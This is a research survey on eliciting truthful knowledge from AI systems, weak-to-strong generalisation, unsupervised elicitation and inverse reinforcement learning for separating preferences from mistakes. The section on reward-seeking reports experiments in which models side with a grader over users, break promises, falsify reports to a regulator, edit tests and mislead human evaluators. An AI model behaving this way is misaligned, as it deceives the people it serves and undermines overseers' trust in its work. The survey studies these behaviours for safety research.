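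*Split Personality Training* (2026) uses the same idea. It has an outside model write the training data and gives that model information about which responses came from a biased prompt. A reviewer who saw only the responses would not have this information. The paper argues that without it, the easiest thing to learn would be to simulate the reviewer. This method rules out copying that reviewer, but the trained model could still copy whatever process wrote the labels.

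*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a model under oversight of varying quality and then, in use, asks it for the answer an ideal evaluator would give. The Alignment Research Center had earlier discussed a similar idea, which was to train a system on a series of increasingly careful evaluators and hope that it would extrapolate to the truth. The system might instead learn to copy an evaluator who is somewhat better than any in the series but still fallible. Marking each label with the evaluator's position in the series would discourage that, but the system could then learn how the labels at each position are produced. If a label were marked with a position that no real evaluator had held, the most likely explanation might be that someone had entered the position by mistake.

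**Penalties on complexity.** A human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, whereas a direct translator only has to define some human concepts in the predictor's terms. A penalty on complexity might therefore favour the translator. However, the translator gets longer the more the predictor's concepts differ from ours. If the predictor describes a room as a set of solid objects, defining "a person" and counting the people is fairly easy. If it describes molecules, atoms or fields, the definition grows at each step, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. At some point the simulator becomes shorter, and the penalty might then favour it instead. This would happen sooner if the simulator could reuse a model of people that the predictor already had.

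Christiano and colleagues found a penalty on computing time more promising than their earlier attempts, because the translator can look up what the predictor has already computed, while the simulator has to analyse the footage again. They couldn't rule out, though, that the human reasoning needed for the training cases takes little computation to reproduce.

One could reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. If two possible worlds produce identical footage, but the diamond is safe in one and gone in the other, the human simulator has to give the same answer in both, while the translator gives different ones. This idea was popular when the Alignment Research Center invited proposals in early 2022 and received 197, according to its *ELK prize results*. However, a reporter could earn the reward by treating the predictor's internal state as a random number and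 using it to pick one of the worlds a person would think possible. Its answers would vary a great deal but have nothing to do with what happened.

A better version rewards answers that help a second AI, for instance to guess the predictor's internal state. Random answers are less useful for that, but the reporter could still earn the reward by encoding information for the second AI in its answers to questions that people can't check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. One can leave out such irrelevant questions, but the Alignment Research Center points out that whenever tampering is possible, the footage also leaves many relevant questions open, including whether there was any tampering.

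**Hiding information about people.** A system that knew nothing about people would have no model of them to reuse. MIRI, an AI safety research institute, has discussed avoiding models of humans for a related reason. Even a very accurate model of people's approval describes how they judge outcomes, not what they would want on reflection. But this information is hard to hide, because people's tools, buildings and writing all reveal a lot about how they think, as do the answers in the training set. In the diamond scenario, those answers might be enough to reconstruct the person's net. More capable systems would also need fewer clues, so hiding information would become less effective as the need for it grew.

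Christiano's own proposed fix tries to remove the imitator's initial advantage by requiring the honest answer and the predicted human answer to agree wherever the human understands the question. Each answer then helps to specify the other, so the system doesn't have to learn the language twice. *Answering questions honestly* describes a problem with one version of this fix and considers the problem basically fatal. The system can meet the requirement with a model of a human who understands nothing, or has "rocks for brains".

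Even so, Christiano put the chance that a solution exists for even the worst case at perhaps 50 percent. The theorems of Friedl and colleagues don't rule one out. They cover methods that depend only on an agent's behaviour, while penalties on complexity or computing time depend on how the agent produces its answers.

### Whether honesty is the simpler rule

Many machine learning researchers expect the problem to be easier in practice. The vault's AI already has to understand what is going on to predict the footage, so the most natural way for it to answer a question may be to put that understanding into words. Christiano and colleagues themselves call this plausible at first sight. It also isn't obvious that the labels have to be perfect. In *Strongly disagree that this reward signal is necessary or sufficient to solve ELK*, a forum commenter asks why rewards for honesty that are usually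 correct couldn't connect a system's model of the world to its answers. In Ben's records, 960 labels support the truthful rule, and the other 40 matter only if the system learns what they have in common.

Theorists have studied a similar question as weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong "student" model trains on the labels of a weaker "teacher". Students often do better than their teachers, and *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists the conditions that earlier theories used to explain this. In those theories, the student can represent more than the teacher, has a heavier or different penalty on complexity, or stops training before it absorbs all of the teacher's errors. The paper studies a student with none of these advantages and finds that training on more of the teacher's labels can help or do harm, depending on the setting.

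*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses how this happens during training. It finds that when data are plentiful, the student corrects the teacher's labels early on, but further training can then make the student worse. We would expect this if a network learned the rule behind Ben's 960 correct records first and the effect of the van later. According to *Trust Functions* (2026), other theoretical work shows that students inherit a teacher's systematic mistakes unless the structure of the data allows them to correct these.

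These results give the optimists only limited support. The student in Oh and colleagues' proof is a small two-layer network with no model of how its teacher thinks, so the argument about reusing such a model doesn't apply to it. A large language model, by contrast, has been trained on a great deal of text about how people think and make mistakes.

Some optimists also expect a system that learns honesty early to stay honest, because they think small updates can keep the reporter honest as the predictor improves. The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is a predictor that develops a second, very different way of predicting alongside the first. The honest reporter can't translate the new method, and adding a human simulator for it may be easier than learning to translate it.

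Whether honesty is the simpler rule therefore depends on the particular network. If its internal concepts are close to ours, the translation between them is short and the optimists are probably right. Christiano and colleagues saw some structure in the language models of 2021 that people could recognise, and a lot that they couldn't. Researchers can test this more directly by asking a trained system questions that they can answer but its labellers would get wrong, and checking whether its answers match theirs or the labellers'.

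Another option is to change what the labels mean. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that would train on "Ben wrote that Alice wanted a walk" instead of "Alice wanted a walk". The longer statement is true even when Ben is mistaken. The system has to estimate the probability of "Alice wanted a walk" separately, as one possible explanation of what Ben wrote. In the notation of the previous section, the records supply J and the system has to infer θ. It can then predict all 1,000 records without treating the 40 mistakes as true.

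In most everyday subjects, though, there would be no direct check on the separate statement. Bengio and colleagues expect the truth to do well because a single fact can explain what many different people say, but they present this as an assumption to test. It looks least safe where everyone makes the same mistake. For example, the false claim that newborns feel no pain would have explained well what doctors said in 1985. Bengio and colleagues also accept that they have only partly solved the problem of latent knowledge, because a system may have beliefs it cannot put into words.

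### From diamonds to wants

Christiano and colleagues consider only questions whose answer would be clear to anyone who knew what had happened. They say that they are not dealing with the complexity or incoherence of human values. They suggest that plain facts may be enough to keep people safe while people work out for themselves what they want.

Questions about what people want are harder in at least one way that the scenario leaves out. Anyone who knew the facts could fill in the "Diamond there?" column in the table above. Suppose the column were instead headed "Did Alice want company?" Her visits to the café might suggest that she did, but she says she only likes the coffee, and she might say something else after thinking about it for a week. Steiner argues that people have no explicit ranking of outcomes, and that what they judge to be good depends on the context, much as what they call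 a heap does. If so, there may be no single answer about what Alice wanted that a translator could report.

Christiano and colleagues discuss a milder case of the same difficulty. Suppose ten guests fall ill after a party, and people who believe that miasma, or bad air, causes flu ask an AI that knows about viruses whether there was miasma. Christiano and colleagues would like the AI to say yes, because something real lies behind the pattern that people use the word for, but to say no if a poisoner had made the guests ill. "What Alice wants" may be a similar expression. It is useful, and claims that use it are often clearly right or wrong, but it may have no exact counterpart in an accurate model of Alice. Friedl and colleagues avoid the issue by assuming that the humans and the agent describe the world with the same variables. Bengio and colleagues would record a contested claim such as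 "torture is wrong" as something a person said, and they don't guarantee that their system would arrive at the moral truth.

The premise about predictable errors, however, is probably more likely to hold for wants than for diamonds. People often err in the same direction when they describe themselves, as the Ethiopian carers who over-reported their handwashing mostly did. An imitator therefore has more errors to learn when the questions are about wants, and the result is harder to check. Researchers can find out which reporter they have trained by hiding the answer about a diamond from the labellers, but for a disputed want they would first have to agree on what the direct translator should say.

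## What experiments on trained models show

Researchers can fairly easily find questions in arithmetic, chess or general knowledge that they can answer but the judges get wrong. It is much harder to find such questions about what somebody wants, so nearly all the experiments on whether systems copy their judges use questions with checkable answers.

### Common misconceptions

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested language models on 817 questions, on subjects such as health, law, finance and politics, that some people would answer falsely because of a misconception. The models had learned by predicting text from the web, where people often repeat such misconceptions. The best model answered 58 percent of the questions truthfully, compared with 94 percent for people.

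Many of the false answers mimicked popular beliefs, and the largest models were generally the least truthful, although larger models did better on other language tasks. Lin and colleagues point out that one would expect this if the models had learned the false answers from their training text. A larger model is better at predicting what people write, including their false claims.

The experiment can't show whether these models had any grasp of the truth. Their training rewarded them only for predicting the next word, so they had the same incentive to continue the text with the misconception whether or not they could distinguish it from the fact.

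### A weak supervisor's mistakes

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, put a small language model in the place of the human judge. They trained it on correct answers to a task and had it label new examples, mistakes included. Then they trained a much larger "student" model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct answers, which gave a ceiling. Their measure is the share of the gap between supervisor and ceiling that the student recovers:

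share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

In one of the smaller experiments, an old image classifier called AlexNet labelled photographs and was right 56.6 percent of the time. A classifier built on a stronger vision model reached 74.9 percent when it learned from correct labels, and 64.2 percent when it learned from AlexNet's. Learning from AlexNet's labels therefore closed 7.6 points of the 18.3-point gap between AlexNet and the classifier trained on correct labels, or about 42 percent, whereas an exact copy of AlexNet would have closed none of it.

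The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family. On 22 language tasks, the students typically recovered more than 20 percent of the gap, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, the students recovered close to none of the gap with the smallest supervisors, but could recover more than 40 percent when the supervisor was only slightly weaker than the student. On the human comparisons that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, the students usually recovered about 10 percent.

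The students did copy some of the supervisor's mistakes. Their rate of agreement with the supervisor was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. When the supervisor was much weaker, the student's accuracy tended to rise early in training and then fall before the student had finished one pass through the data. In a later analysis of a small network, Oh and colleagues found the same pattern. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to learn them.

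Burns and colleagues reduced the copying by adding a term to the training loss that favours confident answers, even when they contradict the label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical share recovered on the language tasks from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent. The added term helped less, or made results worse, when the supervisor and student were close in ability.

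The researchers also varied the kind of mistake while keeping the number of mistakes the same. In one experiment, the student was a simple classifier that used a language model's internal features. The supervisor was the same kind of classifier but used only some of those features, so the student could reproduce every mistake the supervisor made. The student ended up hardly more accurate than the supervisor. The researchers then took correct labels and flipped some at random until the labels were as inaccurate as the supervisor's. A student trained on these was substantially more accurate than its labels. The supervisor's errors resemble Ben's trouble with the parked van, and the random errors resemble his slips of the pen.

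In another experiment, the researchers made the supervisor's verdict trivial to copy by adding a sentence to every question that stated the verdict and asked the student what it thought. The student recovered 0.2 percent of the gap on average, compared with about 20 percent on the original questions. With the confidence term, it recovered about 5 percent, compared with about 80 percent on the original questions.

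This makes the better results less reassuring. A large language model has had much more practice at predicting people than at predicting a small model. If copying a human judge is nearly as easy for it as reading a verdict written in the prompt, it may recover much less than the main experiments suggest. Burns and colleagues raise this concern, and they also worry that their students had already seen good human answers to similar questions on the web. The AlexNet experiment partly addresses the second concern, since the stronger vision model had learned without any labels.

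Later work has found ways to recover more. *Trust Functions* trains a network to predict, from the weak model's internal states, which of its labels are correct, and then trains the student only on the labels predicted to be correct. On tests of world knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy games, this matched and sometimes beat training on correct labels. It would be harder with people, because nobody can read a human labeller's internal states in the same way. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* instead adds a description of the evaluator's suggestibility to each training example. This cut a model's agreement with wrong sums from 47.9 to 21.6 percent on average, although the model kept agreeing in three of the nine training runs.

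### Training without the judges

Human labels can contain human mistakes, so one could try to do without them. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had language models label their own training examples. Their method searches for a set of labels that don't contradict each other, where the model can easily predict each label from the others.

One illustration uses four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on a software test is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. A claim and its reverse can't both be true, but that rule still allows a labelling in which honesty is more harmless than lying while cheating is more harmless than correct code. The model gives this combination a lower probability because, given the label on honesty, it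 predicts a different label on cheating. It gives a higher probability to the labels in which honesty and correct code are both more harmless.

The method gives each set of labels the score

U = α · Σ log P(label | example, all the other labels) − number of contradictions,

where α sets how much predictability counts. The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label that the model thinks most likely given the others, and resolves any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, and sometimes even if the score falls, so as not to get stuck. Finally, the researchers train the model on the labels it has chosen.

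| Task | Labels used for comparison | Accuracy with those labels | Accuracy with the model's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to maths problems | Correct answers | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Telling true answers from misconceptions | Correct answers | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| Guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote | Correct answers | 80.5% | 79.7% |
| Picking the more helpful and harmless reply | One person's judgement per pair | 65.5% | 68.0% |

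The blog posts are the clearest case of a model outperforming human annotators. Five annotators got 60 percent of the test pairs right, about 20 points below the model when it used its own labels. When the researchers prompted the model with the annotators' labels instead, it did not perform to its full ability.

The second row uses the questions from TruthfulQA. A 2024 model with 70 billion parameters could evidently tell most misconceptions from facts, even though it too had learned by predicting human text. The comparison with 2021 isn't exact, since judging a supplied answer may be easier than writing a true one.

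Wen and colleagues also built a reward model from 5,000 comparisons that Claude 4 Sonnet had labelled, and used it to train an assistant. On average the assistant scored as well as one trained with the human labels that Anthropic uses in production. It did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. But the scores came from a production reward model, so they would not reveal any errors in judgement which that model shared with the human labellers.

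In 2026 Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues investigated why the method worked. Showing the model a few examples with *random* labels closed 53 to 93 percent of the gap between an unprompted model and one that saw many correctly labelled examples. Apparently the examples mostly helped the model recognize what kind of question it was facing, and it could work out the answers itself. A simple procedure that fed the model's answers back to it as new examples, after removing contradictions, closed 83 to 100 percent of the gap. When the researchers increased the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, correct labels began to do better. The researchers suggest that larger training runs teach a model new things as well as bringing out what it already knows.

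Shrivastava and colleagues also found a leak in the TruthfulQA test. The rule against contradictions grouped answers by whether they were actually true or false, and gave every answer in a group the same label. The answers in one group named London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg as the biggest European city that does not host a national government. They couldn't all be true, so the model could work out that they were all false without knowing anything about cities. The leak probably doesn't fully explain the method's results on TruthfulQA, because Wen and colleagues had reported only moderately worse results there when they removed the rule. But Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing the method. On the task of picking the better reply, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75 percent and then fell to about 46 percent, with the same settings as in the original work.

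*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why such methods can match training on correct labels. The sets of answers to which a pretrained model assigns higher probability have shorter descriptions when the model is used to encode them. Favouring these simpler sets keeps the system from fitting accidents in a small set of labels. However, widely shared false beliefs are also consistent with each other and common in the model's training text, so they could have short descriptions too. Shrivastava and colleagues give this as a reason not to expect simple methods to bring out superhuman knowledge.

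Researchers had seen a similar problem with an earlier method, which searches a model's internal activity for a feature that behaves consistently, as truth should. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* proved that arbitrary features can meet the same consistency conditions. In its experiments, such methods seemed to find whichever feature was most prominent.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested newer methods on data with a prominent distraction. Some of the methods used no labels, and others learned from labels on a much easier task. In one test, the methods had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a maths problem, and the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions, picked at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points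 of accuracy. When the distraction was instead extra punctuation in one of the solutions, most lost less than 5.

In another test, the prompt asked whether statements from a fact-checking website were true. Nearly every method gave answers that matched the political leaning of the statements better than their accuracy. These experiments used fairly small open models and did not include the fine-tuning method of Wen and colleagues, so they don't overturn its results. They suggest that removing the labels won't reliably stop a system from following somebody's opinion if the opinion stands out more than the truth.

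### Answers that persuade people

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce whatever scores well. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), models trained with an imperfect reward to answer questions and write programs became better at convincing human evaluators but no better at the tasks themselves.

The researchers then trained models with a perfect reward, given only when the answer was correct or the program passed every test. Correctness went up, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, this training did not reward good explanations. The explanations were generally unconvincing, and evaluators tended to say they were unsure.

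So either approval or correctness can rise without the other. But a model could become more persuasive in this way without representing its evaluators at all. If confident answers score well, training can make the model more confident. To find out whether a model acts on its beliefs about its evaluators, researchers have to change those beliefs.

### A grader and a user who want different things

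Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) begin *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* with an example in which a user asks for a random odd number, while a stray block of data describes a grader that rewards even ones. The model reasons that it should give an even number and answers 4. The researchers call this *reward-seeking*, where a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards.

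A single case like this may be a fluke, and a model can act on such beliefs without writing them down. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore changes the beliefs by training. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, news articles, textbooks and other documents in which the model's grader rewards one style of code and its users prefer another. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. They then measured how much more often the first copy used the style rewarded in its own documents than the second copy used that same style.

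The documents have to describe two conflicting preferences. If they described only the grader's preference for a certain style, a model that adopted the style might have inferred that users like it too. This happened in early trials, when one model that the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain style and inferred that the leadership must endorse EU law.

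Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three models they had trained: one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trying to please. On three other sets of tasks, it found that the model meant to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. They attribute this to that model's training rather than to the method, partly because the model already leaned towards the grader before this training. Their explanation is plausible, but the check is still incomplete for the comparison that matters most here, between pleasing the user and pleasing the grader.

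They then tested four snapshots from a single run of reinforcement learning on OpenAI's o3 model, without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the tendency to side with the grader grew during the run. The results changed much less when the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, or either of them against EU law, so later snapshots had not simply become more responsive to authorities in general.

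The style of a program hardly matters, so the researchers repeated the test with honesty in place of style. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it can't finish its task without that tool.

| What the documents describe | Early snapshot breaks its promise | Late snapshot breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
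| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, in which the model has to decide whether to falsify reports to a regulator, showed a similar pattern. Someone who had seen only the late snapshot's 9 percent might have concluded that the model cared about keeping promises.

Models that had learned to cheat also adapted more to the grader's preferences. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks where they learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problem. On one measure of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference was larger in the cheating version than in the original, at 86 points versus 33 for the first model and 15 versus 2 for the second. The invented documents never mentioned this kind of cheating, so the models seem to have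 learned something broader than one way to cheat.

This is the most direct evidence so far that training can make a model follow its judge against the interests of the people the judge is meant to represent. But it comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The invented documents could also be more persuasive about some parties than others, although that wouldn't explain why the same documents had more effect on later snapshots.

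Højmark and colleagues summarise related evidence that Anthropic has reported from its own models. In about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Fable 5's representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

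Like the café example, the test separates what the judge rewards from what somebody else wants, and it does this by changing each of them. It differs from the example in two ways. The imitator in the café reports what Ben would say about Alice, whereas a reward-seeker does whatever it predicts will score well, whether or not that involves repeating anybody's verdict. The graders in these experiments were also automatic programs rather than people.

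### Predicting what people choose

A system can also learn to predict people's choices instead of their verdicts. Binz and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a large language model on more than 10 million choices people made in 160 psychology experiments. The resulting model, Centaur, was better than existing psychological models at predicting the choices of people who were not in its training data. It could also predict choices when the cover story was new and in some unfamiliar tasks.

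Suppose a woman in a gambling experiment keeps returning to a slot machine that pays badly, and Centaur predicts that she will. She may have misremembered which machine pays well, or be checking whether the payouts have changed. Centaur gives the probability that she will choose each machine, which can be the same in both cases. Someone who wanted to help her would need to know her reason, because reminding her of the payouts would help only if she had misremembered them.

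Taking the logarithm of each probability would give a reward function, but only the extreme one from the opening section, in which every mistake counts as something the person wanted. To do better, a researcher has to add a behavioural model. The researcher could still use Centaur, for example to find which new experiment would best distinguish forgetting from checking.

The AI "twins" mentioned earlier predicted survey answers better than choices in economic games, but the surveys and games were about different things. This makes it hard to tell whether what people say is easier to predict than what they choose. A fairer test would be to ask people what they would choose in a game, have them play it, and measure how well the same system predicts both their answers and their choices. If a person's answer and choice differed, researchers would still have to decide which is better evidence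 of what the person wants.

### From checkable answers to wants

The finding that students copy predictable mistakes and average out random ones carries over most easily from science questions to questions about wants. It depends on the pattern of the mistakes and how easily the student can learn them, so there is no obvious reason it should hold only for science. People's mistakes about wants are often in the same direction, so their labels are likely to resemble those of the supervisor whose mistakes the student could reproduce.

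The encouraging results carry over less well to inferring preferences, because the experiments closest to that problem use human judgements as the correct answers. When Burns and colleagues worked with ChatGPT's comparison data, the "correct" labels were people's choices between replies. A student model that recovered the whole performance gap would have predicted those choices as well as a model trained on them. The experiment therefore couldn't distinguish a model that had inferred people's preferences from one that had only learned to predict their judgements.

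The same is true of the last row in Wen and colleagues' table, where the standard was a majority vote of four people. The model's own labels led to better predictions of the majority than one person's labels did. That helps if the one person was careless, but not if all four preferred a confident reply that would have done the patient no good.

Wen and colleagues also designed a task their method could not do. They imagined someone who loves poems about the sun, and made pairs of poems in which only one contained the word "sun". When asked which poem was better, the model did no better than chance, because it could not infer this person's taste from what it had learned about good poetry. Leaving out human labels avoids the judges' mistakes, but it also removes the evidence about what a particular person wants, and many wants can't be inferred without that evidence.

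Some questions about what people want may have no settled answer, and current methods handle such questions badly. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths problems with political claims about what ought to happen. They hoped the methods would be confident about the maths and uncertain about the politics, but the methods were about equally confident about both. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, their summary of the work, reports that a method that repeatedly fed a model's answers back to it marked all the politically liberal answers as correct. Those answers were consistent with each other, so checking for consistency would not have exposed the problem.

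Because there is no answer key for people's real preferences, Højmark and colleagues invented the preferences in their experiment. They wrote the documents that state which coding style the users prefer, so they know the right answer. But the model can then learn the preference from a plain statement and never has to infer it. Their test measures which of two parties' wishes a model follows after reading about both.

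A harder version could leave the statement out. The documents might describe Alice trying the café door and going home, and add that graders reward assistants who treat her as someone who likes walks. A model that suggested another café would have inferred what she wanted and acted on it. If the model suggested the park, the researchers would need to ask further questions to tell whether it had misunderstood Alice or had understood her but followed the graders.

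## How inverse reinforcement learning separates preferences from mistakes

If Alice walks to a café that has already closed, a system may infer that she wanted a coffee or that she wanted a walk, depending on its model of her behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) expresses that model as a formula, so one can change an assumption and see how the conclusion changes.

### The closed café in numbers

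Rawat and Rust trace the Bayesian form of IRL to work by Ramachandran and Amir in 2007. It applies Bayes' rule as the modeller did earlier, but the evidence is a person's actions instead of somebody's judgement:

P(R | actions) ∝ P(R) · P(a₁ | s₁, R) · P(a₂ | s₂, R) · …

Here R is a reward function that the person might have, a₁ is the action she took in state s₁, and so on. The probability of each action comes from Boltzmann rationality, or the noisy-choice rule:

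P(a) ∝ exp(β · Q(a)).

As before, Q(a) is the value she can expect from action a, and a higher β means a more reliable chooser.

Suppose Alice can walk to the café or stay at home. Staying is worth 0 to her, and β is 5. One hypothesis is that she wants coffee, which is worth 1 to her, while the trip itself is worth −0.2. The other is that she just enjoys the walk, which has a net value of 0.5. Before she sets out, the two hypotheses are equally likely. With two options, the rule gives the probability of going as 1 / (1 + exp(−5 · Q(going))).

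| Hypothesis | Value of going | Probability of going |
|---|---|---|
| Wants coffee and knows the café is closed | −0.2 | 0.27 |
| Wants coffee and thinks it 90% likely to be open | 0.9 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.7 | 0.97 |
| Enjoys the walk | 0.5 | 0.92 |

If the system assumes Alice knows the café is closed, the probability that she wants coffee is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.92), or about 0.23. If it instead assumes she thought the café was 90% likely to be open, the probability is 0.97 / (0.97 + 0.92), or about 0.51.

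The second answer is better, but it is hardly higher than the 0.5 the system started with. Setting out for the café is about equally likely under both hypotheses, so it is almost no evidence for either. The system needs to see an action that is more likely under one hypothesis than the other, such as Alice trying the door. If 95 percent of people who wanted coffee would try the door, and only 5 percent of people out for a walk would, then seeing Alice try it raises the probability that she wants coffee to about 0.95.

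More data of the same kind would not correct a system that assumes Alice knows the café's hours. If the hours keep changing and she gets them wrong five times, the system counts the same misleading evidence five times, and the probability that she wants coffee falls to about 0.002. Assuming that Alice chooses more reliably also makes the inference worse. With β at 20, a single trip lowers the probability to 0.02, because such a reliable chooser would hardly ever set out for a coffee she knew she couldn't get.

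Steinhardt and Evans give other cases in which the missing information is about the person's mind. Someone who takes a drug widely known not to work may believe that it works, have picked up the wrong bottle, or want the side effects, and each explanation implies a different preference. If someone keeps forgetting his passwords, a system that doesn't model forgetting might infer that he likes resetting them.

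The noisy-choice rule doesn't even determine whether a departure from the usual choice is a mistake. Ramachandran and Amir treat the randomness as error, but Rawat and Rust explain that economists arrived at the same formula by assuming that people always choose what is best for them. In the economists' model, each option carries an extra reward that the person can see but the researcher can't. If these hidden rewards follow a particular bell-like distribution, the probabilities of a single choice are exactly those given by the noisy-choice rule.

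A commuter cycles on seven drizzly mornings out of ten. The fitted numbers are the same whether the other three mornings were errors or she had a sore knee on each of them. But a helpful assistant might nudge her towards the bicycle in the first case, and should leave her alone in the second.

### Nine days to write a paper

Random noise describes many human failings poorly, because people often make the same mistake repeatedly. Steinhardt and Evans illustrate the problem with an example about procrastination. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Each day she can work, which lowers her utility by 1, or wait, which leaves it unchanged. If she works, she later receives a reward R, minus a tiny penalty that grows with each day of delay. After the deadline she can no longer earn the reward. The system uses her choices to estimate R, which measures how much she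 cares about the paper.

A fully rational Alice would write the paper on the first day if it was worth the effort, and otherwise never. In the example, she waits until the last possible day to write it.

Steinhardt and Evans compare two models of her. The "Optimal" model assumes she is rational apart from an unknown amount of random noise. The "Possibly Discounting" model adds the possibility that she is a hyperbolic discounter, someone who gives too much weight to the immediate future.

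Hyperbolic discounting can produce procrastination. Suppose Alice divides any cost or reward D days away by 1 + D. Writing a paper takes effort that she counts as a cost of 1, and brings a reward of 10 a week after she does the work. Working today is then worth −1 + 10/8, or 0.25. Working tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 10/9, or about 0.61, since tomorrow's effort counts for only half. She therefore decides to work tomorrow, and when tomorrow comes she makes the same calculation again. On the last day she can't put it off, so she works, because 0.25 is better than nothing. Someone who discounted by a constant factor per day would value working tomorrow at a fixed fraction of working today, so she would start at once if the paper was worth writing at all.

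After Alice has waited six days, the Optimal model assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the paper, meaning that R is too small to outweigh the work. An assistant relying on this model might well stop reminding her about it. When she finally writes the paper, the model's estimate of R returns to roughly its starting value. The model can fit the whole sequence only if her choices were very noisy, and very noisy choices carry little information about what she wants. The Possibly Discounting model never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

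The second model succeeds because its designers thought to include procrastination, but it could do harm if the person were making a different mistake. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical student who starts a paper a month ahead, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. He underestimated the work, as people usually do. A system that attributed his behaviour to hyperbolic discounting might conclude that he enjoys long nights of writing, and delete his draft so that he could write it again.

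Even knowing what kind of mistake people make may not be enough to infer their preferences. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies people who discount the future hyperbolically, or in other ways that don't reduce its value by a constant factor per unit of time. It shows that IRL generally can't get enough information from their behaviour to identify the policy that would be best for them.

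### Why a more accurate model of Alice does not help

Christiano argued in a 2015 essay, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, that these problems will not disappear once AI systems can predict people well enough. He supposes that a system has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. It only has to find some reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He calls this the easy version of the problem because nothing remains to be discovered about the person's behaviour, and he considers it wide open.

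Alice's table would include her walks to closed cafés and her eight days of putting off the paper, so a system that used the table to act on her behalf would do these things too. In Christiano's words, a perfectly accurate model leads to "human mimicry and no farther". To do better than Alice, the system needs an error model to separate the entries that reflect what she wants from the mistakes it should not repeat. We can't choose between error models by accuracy, since two of them can divide the table differently and still reproduce every entry.

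Christiano doubts that anyone can simply write down the error model. Human decisions come from a tangle of processes shaped by evolution, not from a rational agent with some noise added. If there is a principled answer to what the brain is optimising, his best guess is something like reproductive success, which is not the preferences researchers want to infer. He expects a full account of human imperfections to be about as hard to write as a full account of human behaviour.

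He accepts that IRL works in narrow domains, where people act more or less rationally and a simple error model is roughly right. Getting from one place to another is such a domain, which fits IRL's success in Google Maps, but designing a city or running a company probably isn't.

With limited data, choosing the model that predicts best can even favour the wrong preferences. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on the hundredth. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts her behaviour correctly 99 percent of the time. A model that includes her goal could be right every time, but a few small errors about how the tasks serve that goal would bring it below 99 percent.

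One reply is that a system that understood the goal would predict finer details, such as which chapters a student reads before an exam. This is plausible, but similar expectations have been wrong before. Linguists expected models that represented the tree structure of sentences to predict the next word better than models that only looked at the preceding words, but for a long time the cruder models predicted better.

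### Learning people's mistakes from data

If nobody can write down the error model, perhaps a system can learn it. Shah and colleagues tried this by modelling a person as a reward function and a "planner", which takes the reward function and the situation and produces her behaviour. The planner contains all her biases. The system uses a neural network as the planner and adjusts both the network and the reward function until together they reproduce what she does.

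Without further assumptions, a system can't separate a person's preferences from her mistakes, because a planner that ignores the reward function could produce the same behaviour. A person who plans perfectly also looks just like one who plans as badly as possible and wants the opposite. Shah and colleagues therefore assumed that people plan in the same way across similar tasks. They tried adding to this in two ways. In the first, the system is told what the person wants in some of the tasks, learns her biases there, and assumes the same biases in the rest. In the second, the system first trains its planner to be optimal and then adjusts it towards the person's actual behaviour.

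One possible way to know exactly what someone wants in a few tasks is to pay them in lottery tickets, a trick from economics that Filan mentioned when he interviewed Shah. Two tickets double the chance of winning, so they are worth exactly twice as much as one to someone who cares about the expected outcome.

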